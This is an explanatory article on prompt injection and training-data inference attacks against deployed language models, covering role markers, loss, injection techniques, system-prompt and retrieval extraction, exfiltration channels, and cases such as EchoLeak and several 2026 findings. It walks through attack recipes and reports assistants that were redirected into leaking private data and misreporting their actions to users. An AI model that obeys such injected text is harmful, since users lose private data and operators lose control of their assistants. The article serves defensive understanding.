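# Prompt injection and training-data inference attacks on public-facing language models

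## How a deployed language model takes in instructions and holds data

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word or word-fragment is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Companies and public bodies offer such models to the public as support assistants and search tools, and many connect them to customer records or internal documents. Outsiders can get private data from these systems in two ways. In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that redirects the model into disclosing data it can access. In an inference attack, the attacker uses the model's answers to work out what was in its training data.

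An online retailer might have a support assistant on its website that anyone can message. A customer writes that a kettle has not arrived and asks whether it is too late to cancel. A useful reply depends on the retailer's rules for the assistant, its cancellation policy and the order record, so the software around the model puts all three into the model's input.

### One sequence of tokens

A component called the tokenizer turns that input into a single sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text, as Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens,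 while rare surnames tend to be split into several.

For the kettle question, the sequence runs roughly like this, from first to last:

| Part | Who wrote it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The retailer | Be brief; discuss only the customer's own orders; a list of available tools |
| User message | Whoever is at the chat window | The question about the kettle |
| Retrieved passages | The retailer's staff, and customers who left reviews | Two paragraphs of cancellation policy, three reviews of the kettle |
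| Tool call | The model | A request to look up the order |
| Tool result | The order database, and a courier who typed a delivery note | Name, address, items, status, the note |
| Answer | The model | The reply that the customer reads |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. The passages come from a retrieval store, a collection of documents that software searches for text related to the question. This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tools are functions that the model can request, such as an order lookup, a refund or an outgoing email. The model only writes the request as text. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the sequence, and the model continues from there.

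A model that can call tools and act on the results is an agent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's loop into six steps: it receives the prompts, retrieves passages, reasons about a plan, writes a tool call, has the call executed, and takes in the result. The loop then returns to the retrieval step, though retrieval and explicit reasoning are optional. One question can take several rounds, and each round lengthens the sequence the model reads.

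Special tokens mark where each part begins and ends. In the format that OpenAI (2025) documents for its gpt-oss models, every message opens with token 200006, followed by the name of a role such as "system" or "user" (or, for a tool result, the name of the tool), and closes with token 200007. The documentation also ranks conflicting instructions by role, with the operator's above the user's and the user's above anything that a tool returns.

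The model's tendency to follow this ranking comes from training. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens" and notes that some models continue the user's message instead of answering it if a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

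The parts of the sequence deserve different amounts of trust. Wang and colleagues count the system prompt and user message as trusted, tool results as untrusted, and retrieved documents as somewhere in between. This ranking suits a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it. It fits the retailer less well, because the retailer's users may be anyone on the internet and its retrieval store includes reviews by strangers. In the table above, only the system prompt and the policy paragraphs come from the retailer's employees.

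### Data in the input and data in the weights

Some of the retailer's private data is in the model's input or accessible through its tools. The kettle buyer's address enters the input when the order lookup returns it. Other customers' addresses are not in the input, but if the lookup accepts any order number, the model can retrieve them with one tool call. The retailer controls this data directly. It can delete a record from the database or restrict the lookup to the logged-in customer, and the change will take effect in the next conversation.

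Other data sits in the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's predictions. Training sets these numbers, usually in stages. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a typical pipeline in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Pretraining uses a huge and uneven collection of internet text, and supervised fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of example answers. Both stages train the model to predict the next token. A later stage rewards the model for answers that people prefer.

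The retailer may add its own training stage, for example by fine-tuning a bought-in model on 50,000 old support conversations so that replies match its house style. The names, addresses and complaints in those conversations then affect the model's weights, and some of that text may remain recoverable. Deleting the original conversations afterwards does not change the model. The retailer also cannot exclude the data from the model for one user, because every user's conversation runs on the same weights.

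People often say an assistant is "trained on our documents" when the documents sit in a retrieval store and were never used to train the model. Where the data is held affects what an attacker can get and what the organisation can undo. Data can also move into the weights later. If the retailer logs this month's chats and fine-tunes the model on them next month, the kettle buyer's address passes from the input into the weights.

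Prompt injection mainly threatens the data in a model's input and whatever its tools can reach, while inference attacks threaten the information about training data held in its weights. The division is loose because a person with only the chat window can sometimes get a model to output its training text.

### Next-token probabilities and loss

Inference attacks rest on a measurable quantity. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To measure how well the model predicts an existing text, one looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

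loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities, each given all the text before that token. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a small probability adds a lot.

Suppose one of the old support conversations contains the delivery note "parcel left with neighbour". Count each word as one token, and let the probabilities (invented here) be as follows before and after the retailer's fine-tuning:

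| Token | Probability before | −ln p | Probability after | −ln p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parcel | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| left | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| with | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| neighbour | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| **Loss (average)** | | **1.15** | | **0.22** |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the model would produce the whole phrase at this point if it drew each token at random according to its probability. That chance rises from 1% to about 41%.

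Next-token training is meant to reduce the model's loss on the training texts. The training software takes a batch of texts, computes the model's loss on them, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that loss, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Loss also falls on texts outside the training set, but only through the patterns they share with the training texts. So a text from the training set tends to end up with a lower loss than a similar text that the developer left out.

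An attacker can use that difference as a clue, but it is weak on its own, because a common phrase like "thank you for contacting us" will have a low loss in almost any model, whether or not that exact line was in the training data. Tong and colleagues note that the difference also shrinks for individual texts as developers train larger models on more data with fewer passes over it.

### What an outsider can see

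What the deployment exposes determines whether an attacker can compute a loss. The retailer's chat window exposes the least, because the attacker can only send text and read the replies. This is the most limited form of black-box access, which means being able to send inputs and see outputs without seeing the weights. The attacker can't see the system prompt, retrieved passages or tool results unless the model repeats them.

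Some developers sell access to a model through a programming interface that also returns token probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows that such a response includes the log probability of each token in the model's reply and of the most likely alternatives to it. These figures describe text the model generated, so an attacker must do further work to get the loss of a chosen text, such as a particular customer's complaint.

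This kind of access seems to be narrowing. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users quoted an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, though several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still returned some with reasoning switched off. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user of Google's forum reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log probabilities but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. These are users' reports, not stated policies.

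A fine-tuning service lets an outsider influence a model's weights without seeing them. As OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes, the customer uploads example prompts with the desired responses, and the developer trains a customised version of its model on them. NIST warns that such interfaces increase the risk that an attacker will extract training data. Access is shrinking here too, at least at OpenAI, which closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

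If a model's weights are open, the outsider can download the whole model. Anyone with suitable hardware can then compute the exact loss of any text as many times as they like, and no provider can log or limit the attempts. If the retailer built its assistant on an open model, an attacker can study that base model closely but can still reach the retailer's fine-tuned version only through the chat window.

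Parts of a closed model may be public. Tong and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google have published their tokenizers so that customers can check bills based on token counts, and developers typically build a tokenizer from the same kind of text as the model's pretraining data.

### What the attacks are called

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, as a visitor to the retailer's chat window might. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts it in content the model reads, such as a product review or the courier's delivery note. An indirect attacker does not need to open the chat window, and the victim is often the customer using it.

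Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a blog post of 12 September. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which a line of user text overrode an instruction to translate it. Willison saw that many applications had the same weakness because their developers joined their own instructions to whatever the user typed. He named the problem after SQL injection, in which a program pastes untrusted text into a database command and the database executes part of that text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

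A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its developer forbids, such as instructions for a crime. The techniques overlap with those of direct prompt injection, and NIST classifies both as direct prompting attacks. But a jailbreak does not require a third party or anyone's private data.

Membership inference means deciding whether a record the attacker already holds was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives a medical example of the harm. If a hospital trained a model on the records of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was among them can reveal that the person has the disease. NIST credits Homer and colleagues with the first such attack, which used genomic data. Shokri and colleagues later attacked models on commercial machine-learning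 services, with only black-box access. Against models that sorted shoppers into classes, each trained on 10,000 retail purchase records, their attack reached a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, where guessing would have scored 50%. Those models were small classifiers, and the figures do not carry over to large language models.

Extraction means getting a model to output training text word for word, or nearly so. An example would be getting the retailer's assistant to print a paragraph from a complaint in those 50,000 old conversations.

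Reconstruction means working out all or part of a training record from the model's behaviour, including parts that the model never outputs. An attacker who knows a customer's name and town, and can see token probabilities, might compare the probability the model assigns to each street in that town as the next words of the address. The attacker could then identify the right street even if the assistant never outputs it.

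## How injected text redirects a model

To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only has to get text into the sequence that the model reads. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

### An indirect injection, step by step

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents in simulated settings. One scenario involved a shopping assistant much like the retailer's:

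1. The attacker writes a product review. Its comment field contains a fake update to the platform's policy, with instructions for the assistant.
2. A customer asks the assistant to post a five-star review, and a tool fetches the existing reviews.
3. The software adds the tool's result to the model's input, including the attacker's comment.
4. The model continues the sequence. Its continuation follows the fake policy instead of the customer's request, and it writes a tool call that posts a one-star review.
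5. Ordinary software carries out the call. The model then tells the customer that the five-star review went up, as the attacker's comment also instructed.

The customer starts the attack without knowing it, and the tool call runs with whatever access the customer's session has.

Greshake and colleagues gave the first systematic account of this kind of attack, including how an attacker can deliver the text. The attacker can post it where a search will find it, perhaps using search-engine optimisation to improve the odds, or email it to someone whose assistant reads incoming mail. The attacker can also insert an instruction into text that people copy from a website, so that the victim pastes the attack into the chat window. This last method falls somewhere between direct and indirect injection.

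Researchers tested injected instructions on Bing Chat, on the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and on a chat application they built with mock tools for search, email and memory. For Bing Chat, they put the instructions in a web page's HTML comments, which are hidden from a person viewing the page but could be read by the browser's chat sidebar. In one session, the injected text told the chatbot to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not suggest how. The chatbot asked about the user's work and, when the user said they were a journalist, asked whether they wrote under a pen name.

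In the mock application, the model copied part of an injection into its long-term memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read back the previous conversation. Then the injection took effect again. A mock email assistant forwarded the malicious message to the user's contacts. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed such text when it came from a web page.

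These were demonstrations, mostly on prepared content, and they do not give a success rate. The Copilot attack became much less effective inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues showed that the route exists and that an attacker can use it for many purposes, from fraud to disabling a service.

### A direct injection

A visitor to the retailer's site might type a message that poses as a note from the technical staff and asks for somebody else's order. The software places this message after the system prompt. If the model follows it, the model requests the order through the lookup tool. If the tool accepts any order number, it returns the record, and the reply shows the visitor a stranger's address. An attack to obtain the system prompt doesn't need a tool, since that text is already in the model's input.

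A direct attacker sees each reply and can reword the message until something works. An indirect attacker often has to write without seeing the victim's conversation, but gains the victim's access. That access is much more valuable than a visitor's session if the victim is an employee whose assistant can search the whole customer database.

### Why the model follows the wrong text

A conventional program can receive commands and data through separate interfaces, but an agent keeps both in one sequence. Wang and colleagues trace the vulnerability to the lack of isolation between parts of the sequence that deserve different levels of trust. Training adds to the problem because it teaches the model to follow instructions written in ordinary language, and an instruction in a review is written in the same language as one in the system prompt. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*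 (2026) argues that this ability makes the models both useful and vulnerable.

The special tokens that mark each role should help here, since they show the model which text came from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much these markers matter inside the network. They wrapped copies of the same passages of ordinary web text in different role markers, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the marker from the model's internal activations. Because only the markers differed between copies, the probe could learn only their effect on the activations.

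They then wrapped real user messages in the markers for tool output, which is roughly what happens in an indirect injection. Across four open-weight models, the probe gave the "user" role an average probability of 76% to 88% and "tool" never more than 20%, even though the markers labelled the text as tool output. So the rest of the network receives much the same signal from text that sounds like a user as from text that a user really sent.

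The probe's ratings also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 simulated attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least user-like and 70% of the time when it rated the command most user-like. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is an open question whether the largest commercial models represent roles the same way.

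### Target task and injected task

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, give the attack a formal definition. The application has a target task, made up of an instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The attacker has an injected task, with an instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. When nobody interferes, the application returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where f is the model and ⊕ means joining one string to the end of another. The attacker replaces xᵗ with compromised data:

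x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ)

The function A specifies how the attacker combines the three pieces. The application now returns f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃), and the attack succeeds if this response accomplishes the injected task instead of the target task.

Their running example is a hiring tool. The target instruction asks whether an applicant has three years' experience with a piece of software, yes or no, and the target data is the applicant's CV. The injected instruction is to print something, and the injected data is the word "yes". The simplest recipe adds both to the end of the CV. A longer one combines several tricks:

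x̃ = xᵗ ⊕ c ⊕ r ⊕ c ⊕ i ⊕ sᵉ ⊕ xᵉ

Here c is a special character such as a line break, r is a fake answer to the target task, and i is a sentence dismissing the earlier instructions.

The definition lets a tester measure an attack's success by giving the model the injected task on its own and checking whether the attacked application returns the same response. It can also cover direct injection if one treats the system prompt as sᵗ and the visitor's message as xᵗ.

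It fits less well when the user wants the model to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues call such tasks context-dependent and give the example of an agent that has to follow a configuration file. If a customer asks an assistant to follow the returns instructions in an email, part of xᵗ is supposed to direct the model. The application therefore can't ignore every instruction in the data and has to identify which ones the customer meant.

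### The cues that attackers exploit

Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attempts into 27 strategies and found that each attempt used about four on average. Attackers therefore tend to combine the families of attack rather than choose one.

The crudest injection is a plain command placed somewhere in a document. Attackers often add a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, or a few line breaks to suggest that a new part of the input has begun.

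An attacker can also make the user's task look finished by writing a fake answer to it and putting the injected instruction after that answer. If the attacker can guess the task, the fake answer can match it, such as a one-line summary of the document. Otherwise, a general statement that the task is complete is enough. This probably works because chat models learn from conversations in which a new request tends to follow a completed answer. Some competitors forged whole exchanges in which the user appeared to approve the harmful action.

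Competitors forged authority by imitating system prompts, administrators, error logs and the markers that separate one role's text from another's. Some presented the conversation as a simulation and supplied a fake control panel for it. Even a bare statement about where the text comes from has an effect. Ye and colleagues put one fixed command inside 212 framings, 24% of which declared that the text came from the user. Those framings made up the entire top 5% by the probe's score for how user-like the command was.

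Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and their later output relies on it, so an attacker can exploit them by imitating that working. Ye and colleagues had a second model write fake reasoning in the target model's style and inserted it in user messages and web pages. Absurd justifications for a forbidden request, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers reworded the fake reasoning to keep the argument but lose the style, success fell from 61% to 10%, which is fairly strong evidence that the attack depends mostly on the style. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker of the same name, trained by OpenAI, that used the same technique.

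An injected instruction can also be disguised as a step that the user's task requires. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user books a tutoring session and the attacker wants the agent to record blood-pressure readings with an unrelated health tool. The strongest attacking model in the study was better than the weaker ones at making the unwanted tool call look like a source of data for the legitimate one. Training a model to ignore this cue seems especially hard, because real tool results often do determine what an agent should do next.

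Attackers can hide any of these payloads from people or from filters. White text on a white CV is invisible to a person reading a printout, but software still extracts it. Invisible Unicode characters and encodings such as Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols, can also hide a payload. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so the first page contains little to detect. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 27 concealed the payload.

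Some of those papers used automated search to find strings that steer the model but mean little or nothing to a human reader. One method requires the model's weights, because it calculates which changes to the string would make the attacker's desired output more likely. Others try variations and keep the ones that work.

Injected instructions can also be hidden in images, as in an early example that Greshake and colleagues built for a model that accepts both text and images. The risk is more common for agents that operate a computer through screenshots, because everything on the screen, including advertisements, reaches the model as part of an image. A filter that checks only text will miss these instructions.

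### The comparison with SQL injection

Parameterised queries are an effective defence against SQL injection. Suppose the retailer's website looks up orders by surname. If the program pastes the visitor's text straight into its database command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a surname and change what the command does. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder for the surname and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats the visitor's text as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

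*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a parser can tell code from data in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, which natural language lacks.

David C made the same comparison with SQL injection for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025 and argued that it gives developers false hope. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a developer can enforce the separation, but a language model uses all of its input in the same way, to predict the next token. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be".

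The article instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

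*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. Such a model cannot reliably recover where a piece of text came from, and untrusted text enters the computation that controls its behaviour. Finite training also cannot guarantee the right response to every possible wording of an instruction. The proof does not show how rare successful attacks could become, and it does not rule out perfect prevention in models with a different architecture.

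*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested one such architecture. A standard model first converts each token to a list of numbers, and a given token gets the same list whether it appears in an instruction or in a document. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the lists for data tokens, so instructions and data are represented differently from the first layer. This lowered attack success without any training on attacks, for instance from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text tasks. Some attacks still succeeded because the model has to learn from examples how to use this difference. The method also assumes that the surrounding software can identify in advance which text is data, which is reasonable for incoming email but harder to meet for a general-purpose chatbot.

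### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers reply to the argument from SQL that a model without a hard boundary between instructions and data might still learn to give each source the right weight, much as an employee learns that a manager's request counts for more than a stranger's note. OpenAI attempts this with its ranking of roles, and Wallace and colleagues describe its use against both direct and indirect injection. David C lists such training among the current approaches, but regards it as imposing a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have one.

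The two sides apply somewhat different standards. A parameterised query gives a guarantee, whereas training can only make failures less likely, which may be enough for some uses. The size of the reduction depends on what the model has learned. According to Ye and colleagues, a model that identifies where text came from should resist an instruction in a web page however the attacker words it, but one that has memorised what attacks usually look like will do well only until somebody finds a new wording.

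A test that uses only familiar, obviously harmful attacks can't distinguish between these. Kurakin and colleagues therefore chose attacker goals that were mostly harmless and unrelated to the user's request, like the blood-pressure readings. To pass that test, a model has to disregard the instruction because of where it came from, rather than because it looks dangerous.

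## How a redirected model gives away private data

In a public chatbot without tools, a redirected model can disclose the system prompt, the passages from the retrieval store and the conversation. The attacker is the person using the chat, who reads the data in the model's replies.

### System prompts

The simplest way to get a system prompt is to ask the model to repeat it. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how often this works across 11 models and 853 prompts from three collections. They used only the text of the replies, as an outsider would.

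The attack sent up to 105 differently worded requests for each prompt. A model sometimes replies with a plausible but made-up prompt, so the researchers trained a classifier to compare the replies and pick the one most likely to be genuine. Made-up prompts tend to vary between replies, while the real one stays much the same. The researchers counted an extraction as successful if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order.

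By this measure the attack recovered 68% of prompts from Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, 86% from GPT-4 and 95% from Llama-2-chat-70B. Under a stricter test, which required every sentence to match word for word, the rates ranged from 43% to 74%. The role markers in GPT-4 and Llama-2-chat did not prevent the leaks.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. It completely stopped the original attack on the three models they tested. They then asked for the system prompt with a symbol between the words, or in a simple cipher, and again recovered 68% to 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B. Alpaca-7B leaked almost nothing this time, apparently because it was too weak to follow the formatting request. This kind of filter therefore becomes less useful as models get better at following instructions.

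On live products, the researchers asked for the prompt in another language and translated it back. They obtained consistent prompts from Bard, Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude 3, but could check only Claude's, because Anthropic had made a version public. The extracted text was close to the public version, with three sentences missing and one added. The same differences appeared in several languages, so Anthropic had probably revised the prompt in the meantime.

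These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to the assistants of 2026. *CoSnitch* (2026), by the security company Varonis, gives more recent evidence that a chatbot can disclose how its own product works. It describes how researchers asked Microsoft's Copilot Personal why it could not run a prompt automatically. Copilot refused each time but gave technical reasons, and in one refusal it described an undocumented setting that would run the prompt automatically. The researchers tried the setting, and it worked.

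The retailer loses little if a visitor learns that its assistant was told to be brief. But the system prompt also lists the assistant's tools, which helps an attacker plan the next step, and staff may have added a discount code or a password. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "prompts are not secrets", so the retailer would be wise to write its prompt as if visitors could read it.

### Retrieval stores

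A retrieval store may hold thousands of documents, but only a few passages enter the model's input at a time. An attacker's message therefore needs both a question that makes the search software fetch passages on some topic and a request to copy them out. The attacker then repeats the message with other questions.

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, first tried this on open-weight models. They filled a store with 1,165 Wikipedia articles too recent to be in the models' training data. To imitate an attacker who knows nothing about the contents, they sent 230 questions from an old trivia-style dataset. On a scale where 100 means the reply matched the retrieved passages exactly, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat scored 80 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 scored 99. Four instruction-trained models scored an average of 66 points higher than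 their versions from before that training, so instruction training seems to account for much of the weakness.

The team then attacked 25 custom GPTs in fields such as law, medicine and finance. People build these versions of ChatGPT by uploading their own files. The simple request failed, so the researchers extracted the system prompt, which named the tool that searched the files, and wrote a new request around that tool. All 25 leaked text from their files, 17 on the first query and the other eight on the second. Each query yielded about 750 words.

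With 100 queries, the researchers recovered 42% of a 77,000-word novel from one GPT and 3% of a 1.57-million-word collection from another. The 3% amounts to more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the novel. The novel may have been in the model's training data, which could have made it easier to reproduce.

The attacks on custom GPTs date from March 2024, and OpenAI's products have changed since then. Still, simply forbidding a model to repeat its documents is unlikely to protect them much. When Qi and colleagues added such an instruction to the system prompt of a Llama 3 model, the share of text they could reconstruct fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%.

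The damage to the retailer depends on what staff put in the document store. The cancellation policy and the kettle reviews are already public. If the store also includes supplier contracts or notes on complaints, a visitor may be able to copy those, unless the search software checks who is asking. An attacker who already has a document can also try to find out whether the store contains it, which is a form of membership inference.

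### Three conditions for theft

Once an assistant has tools, an attacker can steal private data through it without using the chat. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together make this possible: the agent can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The third allows exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read.

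The retailer's assistant meets all three conditions if it can look up orders, read reviews and send email. An attacker can post a kettle review that contains an instruction. When a kettle buyer asks about the delivery and the product, the software fetches the order and the review, and the redirected model emails the buyer's name and address to the attacker.

If the retailer removes the order lookup, an attacker can steal much less through the same review. The buyer might still type an address into the chat, which would put private data in the conversation itself. Willison's conditions concern only data theft, so removing the lookup doesn't rule out other damage, such as the attacker making the assistant quote a false refund policy.

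Untrusted content is hard to remove completely. The retailer can drop the reviews, but the order record still includes the courier's note and perhaps a gift message from another customer. Removal is nearly impossible for an assistant that reads email, since anyone who knows the address can put text in the inbox.

The retailer could instead remove the email tool and every other way for the model to send data to outsiders. A redirected model could then repeat the buyer's address only to the buyer, and the person who wrote the review would not receive it.

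Blocking outgoing messages would not stop a direct attacker, who both supplies the untrusted text and reads the reply. The chat window alone meets two of the conditions, so the risk depends on what private data the assistant can reach. Restricting the order lookup to the logged-in customer's own orders is therefore much more useful against this attacker. Some agent designs are built around removing one of the conditions, though each removal also prevents the assistant from doing something it was meant to do.

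### How the data gets out

A redirected model can send private data through an email tool, but many attacks use a less obvious channel, the web address. When software requests a page or an image, the server that hosts it receives the full address. The model can add private text to the end of an address on the attacker's server, and when that address is requested, the attacker can read the text in the server's log.

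If the model presents the address as a link, the request is sent only when the user clicks it. If the address belongs to an image, the chat application may send the request automatically to display the image. An agent that can read web pages can make the request itself.

Attackers can also extract private data through tools that publish text. Willison gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The connector could read private code and public bug reports, which an attacker might have written, and it could create pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. An attacker could get the model to put private material in a pull request, then read it there. At the retailer, a tool that posts reviews on a customer's behalf would work the same way.

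Willison lists 17 findings of this type in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic, reported between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through. This stops the demonstrated theft but leaves the model as easy to redirect as before. It also doesn't protect people who connect tools from different vendors themselves.

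### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research team, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the team's own account. In outline, the attack ran as follows:

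1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot in its text.
2. The email stayed in the inbox. The employee did not have to open it.
3. Copilot's retrieval software added the email to the model's input, which also contained the employee's private material.
4. The model followed the instructions, picked out private information and wrote it into a web address.
5. A request to that address delivered the information to the attacker's server.

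In a blog post, Willison calls EchoLeak an extended variant of earlier attacks that sent out stolen data when the user clicked a link. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Aim's researchers needed no click. Data can leave without one through an image address, for example.

Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability tracker, mentions chat histories, Teams conversations and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint among the private data the attack could reach. Aim Labs called the technique "LLM Scope Violation" and warned that it might work on other assistants that use retrieval.

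Microsoft fixed the flaw and registered it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The catalogue's one-sentence description does not include the step Microsoft changed. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it to steal data in a real attack.

### The findings of 2026

Security companies published several more attacks of this kind in 2026. The table compares four of them with EchoLeak. All five are researchers' demonstrations, and none of the published accounts describes a real theft.

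| Finding | Product | What the victim did | How the data left | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Received an email | A web address | Fixed by June 2025 |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Clicked a link to a Microsoft site | A request sent through Bing | Fixed by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link to Copilot | Copilot's web-reading tool | Fixed on 18 August 2026 |
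| Grok chat histories, August 2026 | xAI's Grok | Asked for a summary of a web page | Grok's web-reading tool | No reply; attack still worked on 19 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Received an email, then made an ordinary request | An image address, a link to a saved file, or code | Fixed between 17 September and 15 November 2026 |

SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft Copilot, combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that one was a timing error in the component that strips unsafe formatting from Copilot's output. The other let an attacker make Bing send a request to a chosen address. Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that the chain could expose emails, meeting details and one-time login codes. Varonis, whose researchers found the flaw, rated it critical,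 while Microsoft rated it medium because the victim had to click a link.

CoSnitch, from the same company, affected the consumer version of Copilot rather than Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker's link opened Copilot in the victim's logged-in session and ran a prompt contained in the link, using the undocumented setting that Copilot had disclosed. If the victim had connected Gmail, for instance, Copilot could search the inbox and send what it found to the attacker's server. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password. Training a model to rank its sources does not help much against this attack, because the attacker's text arrives as the user's own message. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft took about eight months to finish fixing it.

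The attack on Grok began with a web page that contained encrypted text, the key and an instruction to decrypt the text. As Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) explains, a filter that only scans the page finds no harmful instruction, because the instruction appears only after a program decrypts the text. Grok ran that program in its own code environment and followed the decrypted instruction. It put the user's chat history into a web address and loaded the address without asking for confirmation.

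Adversa AI reported this to xAI on 3 June 2026 and tried again on 4 and 10 August, but received no response, according to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*. The researchers also used the technique to jailbreak Google's Gemini, without stealing data. They could not report the jailbreak through Google's disclosure programme, which excludes jailbreaks. Their success rate against Gemini fell sharply over the summer, and they do not know why.

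All these researchers work for security vendors, which benefit from alarming findings. Microsoft's fixes are good evidence that the Copilot flaws were real. The Grok finding has no such confirmation, and SecurityWeek's article relies on Adversa AI's account.

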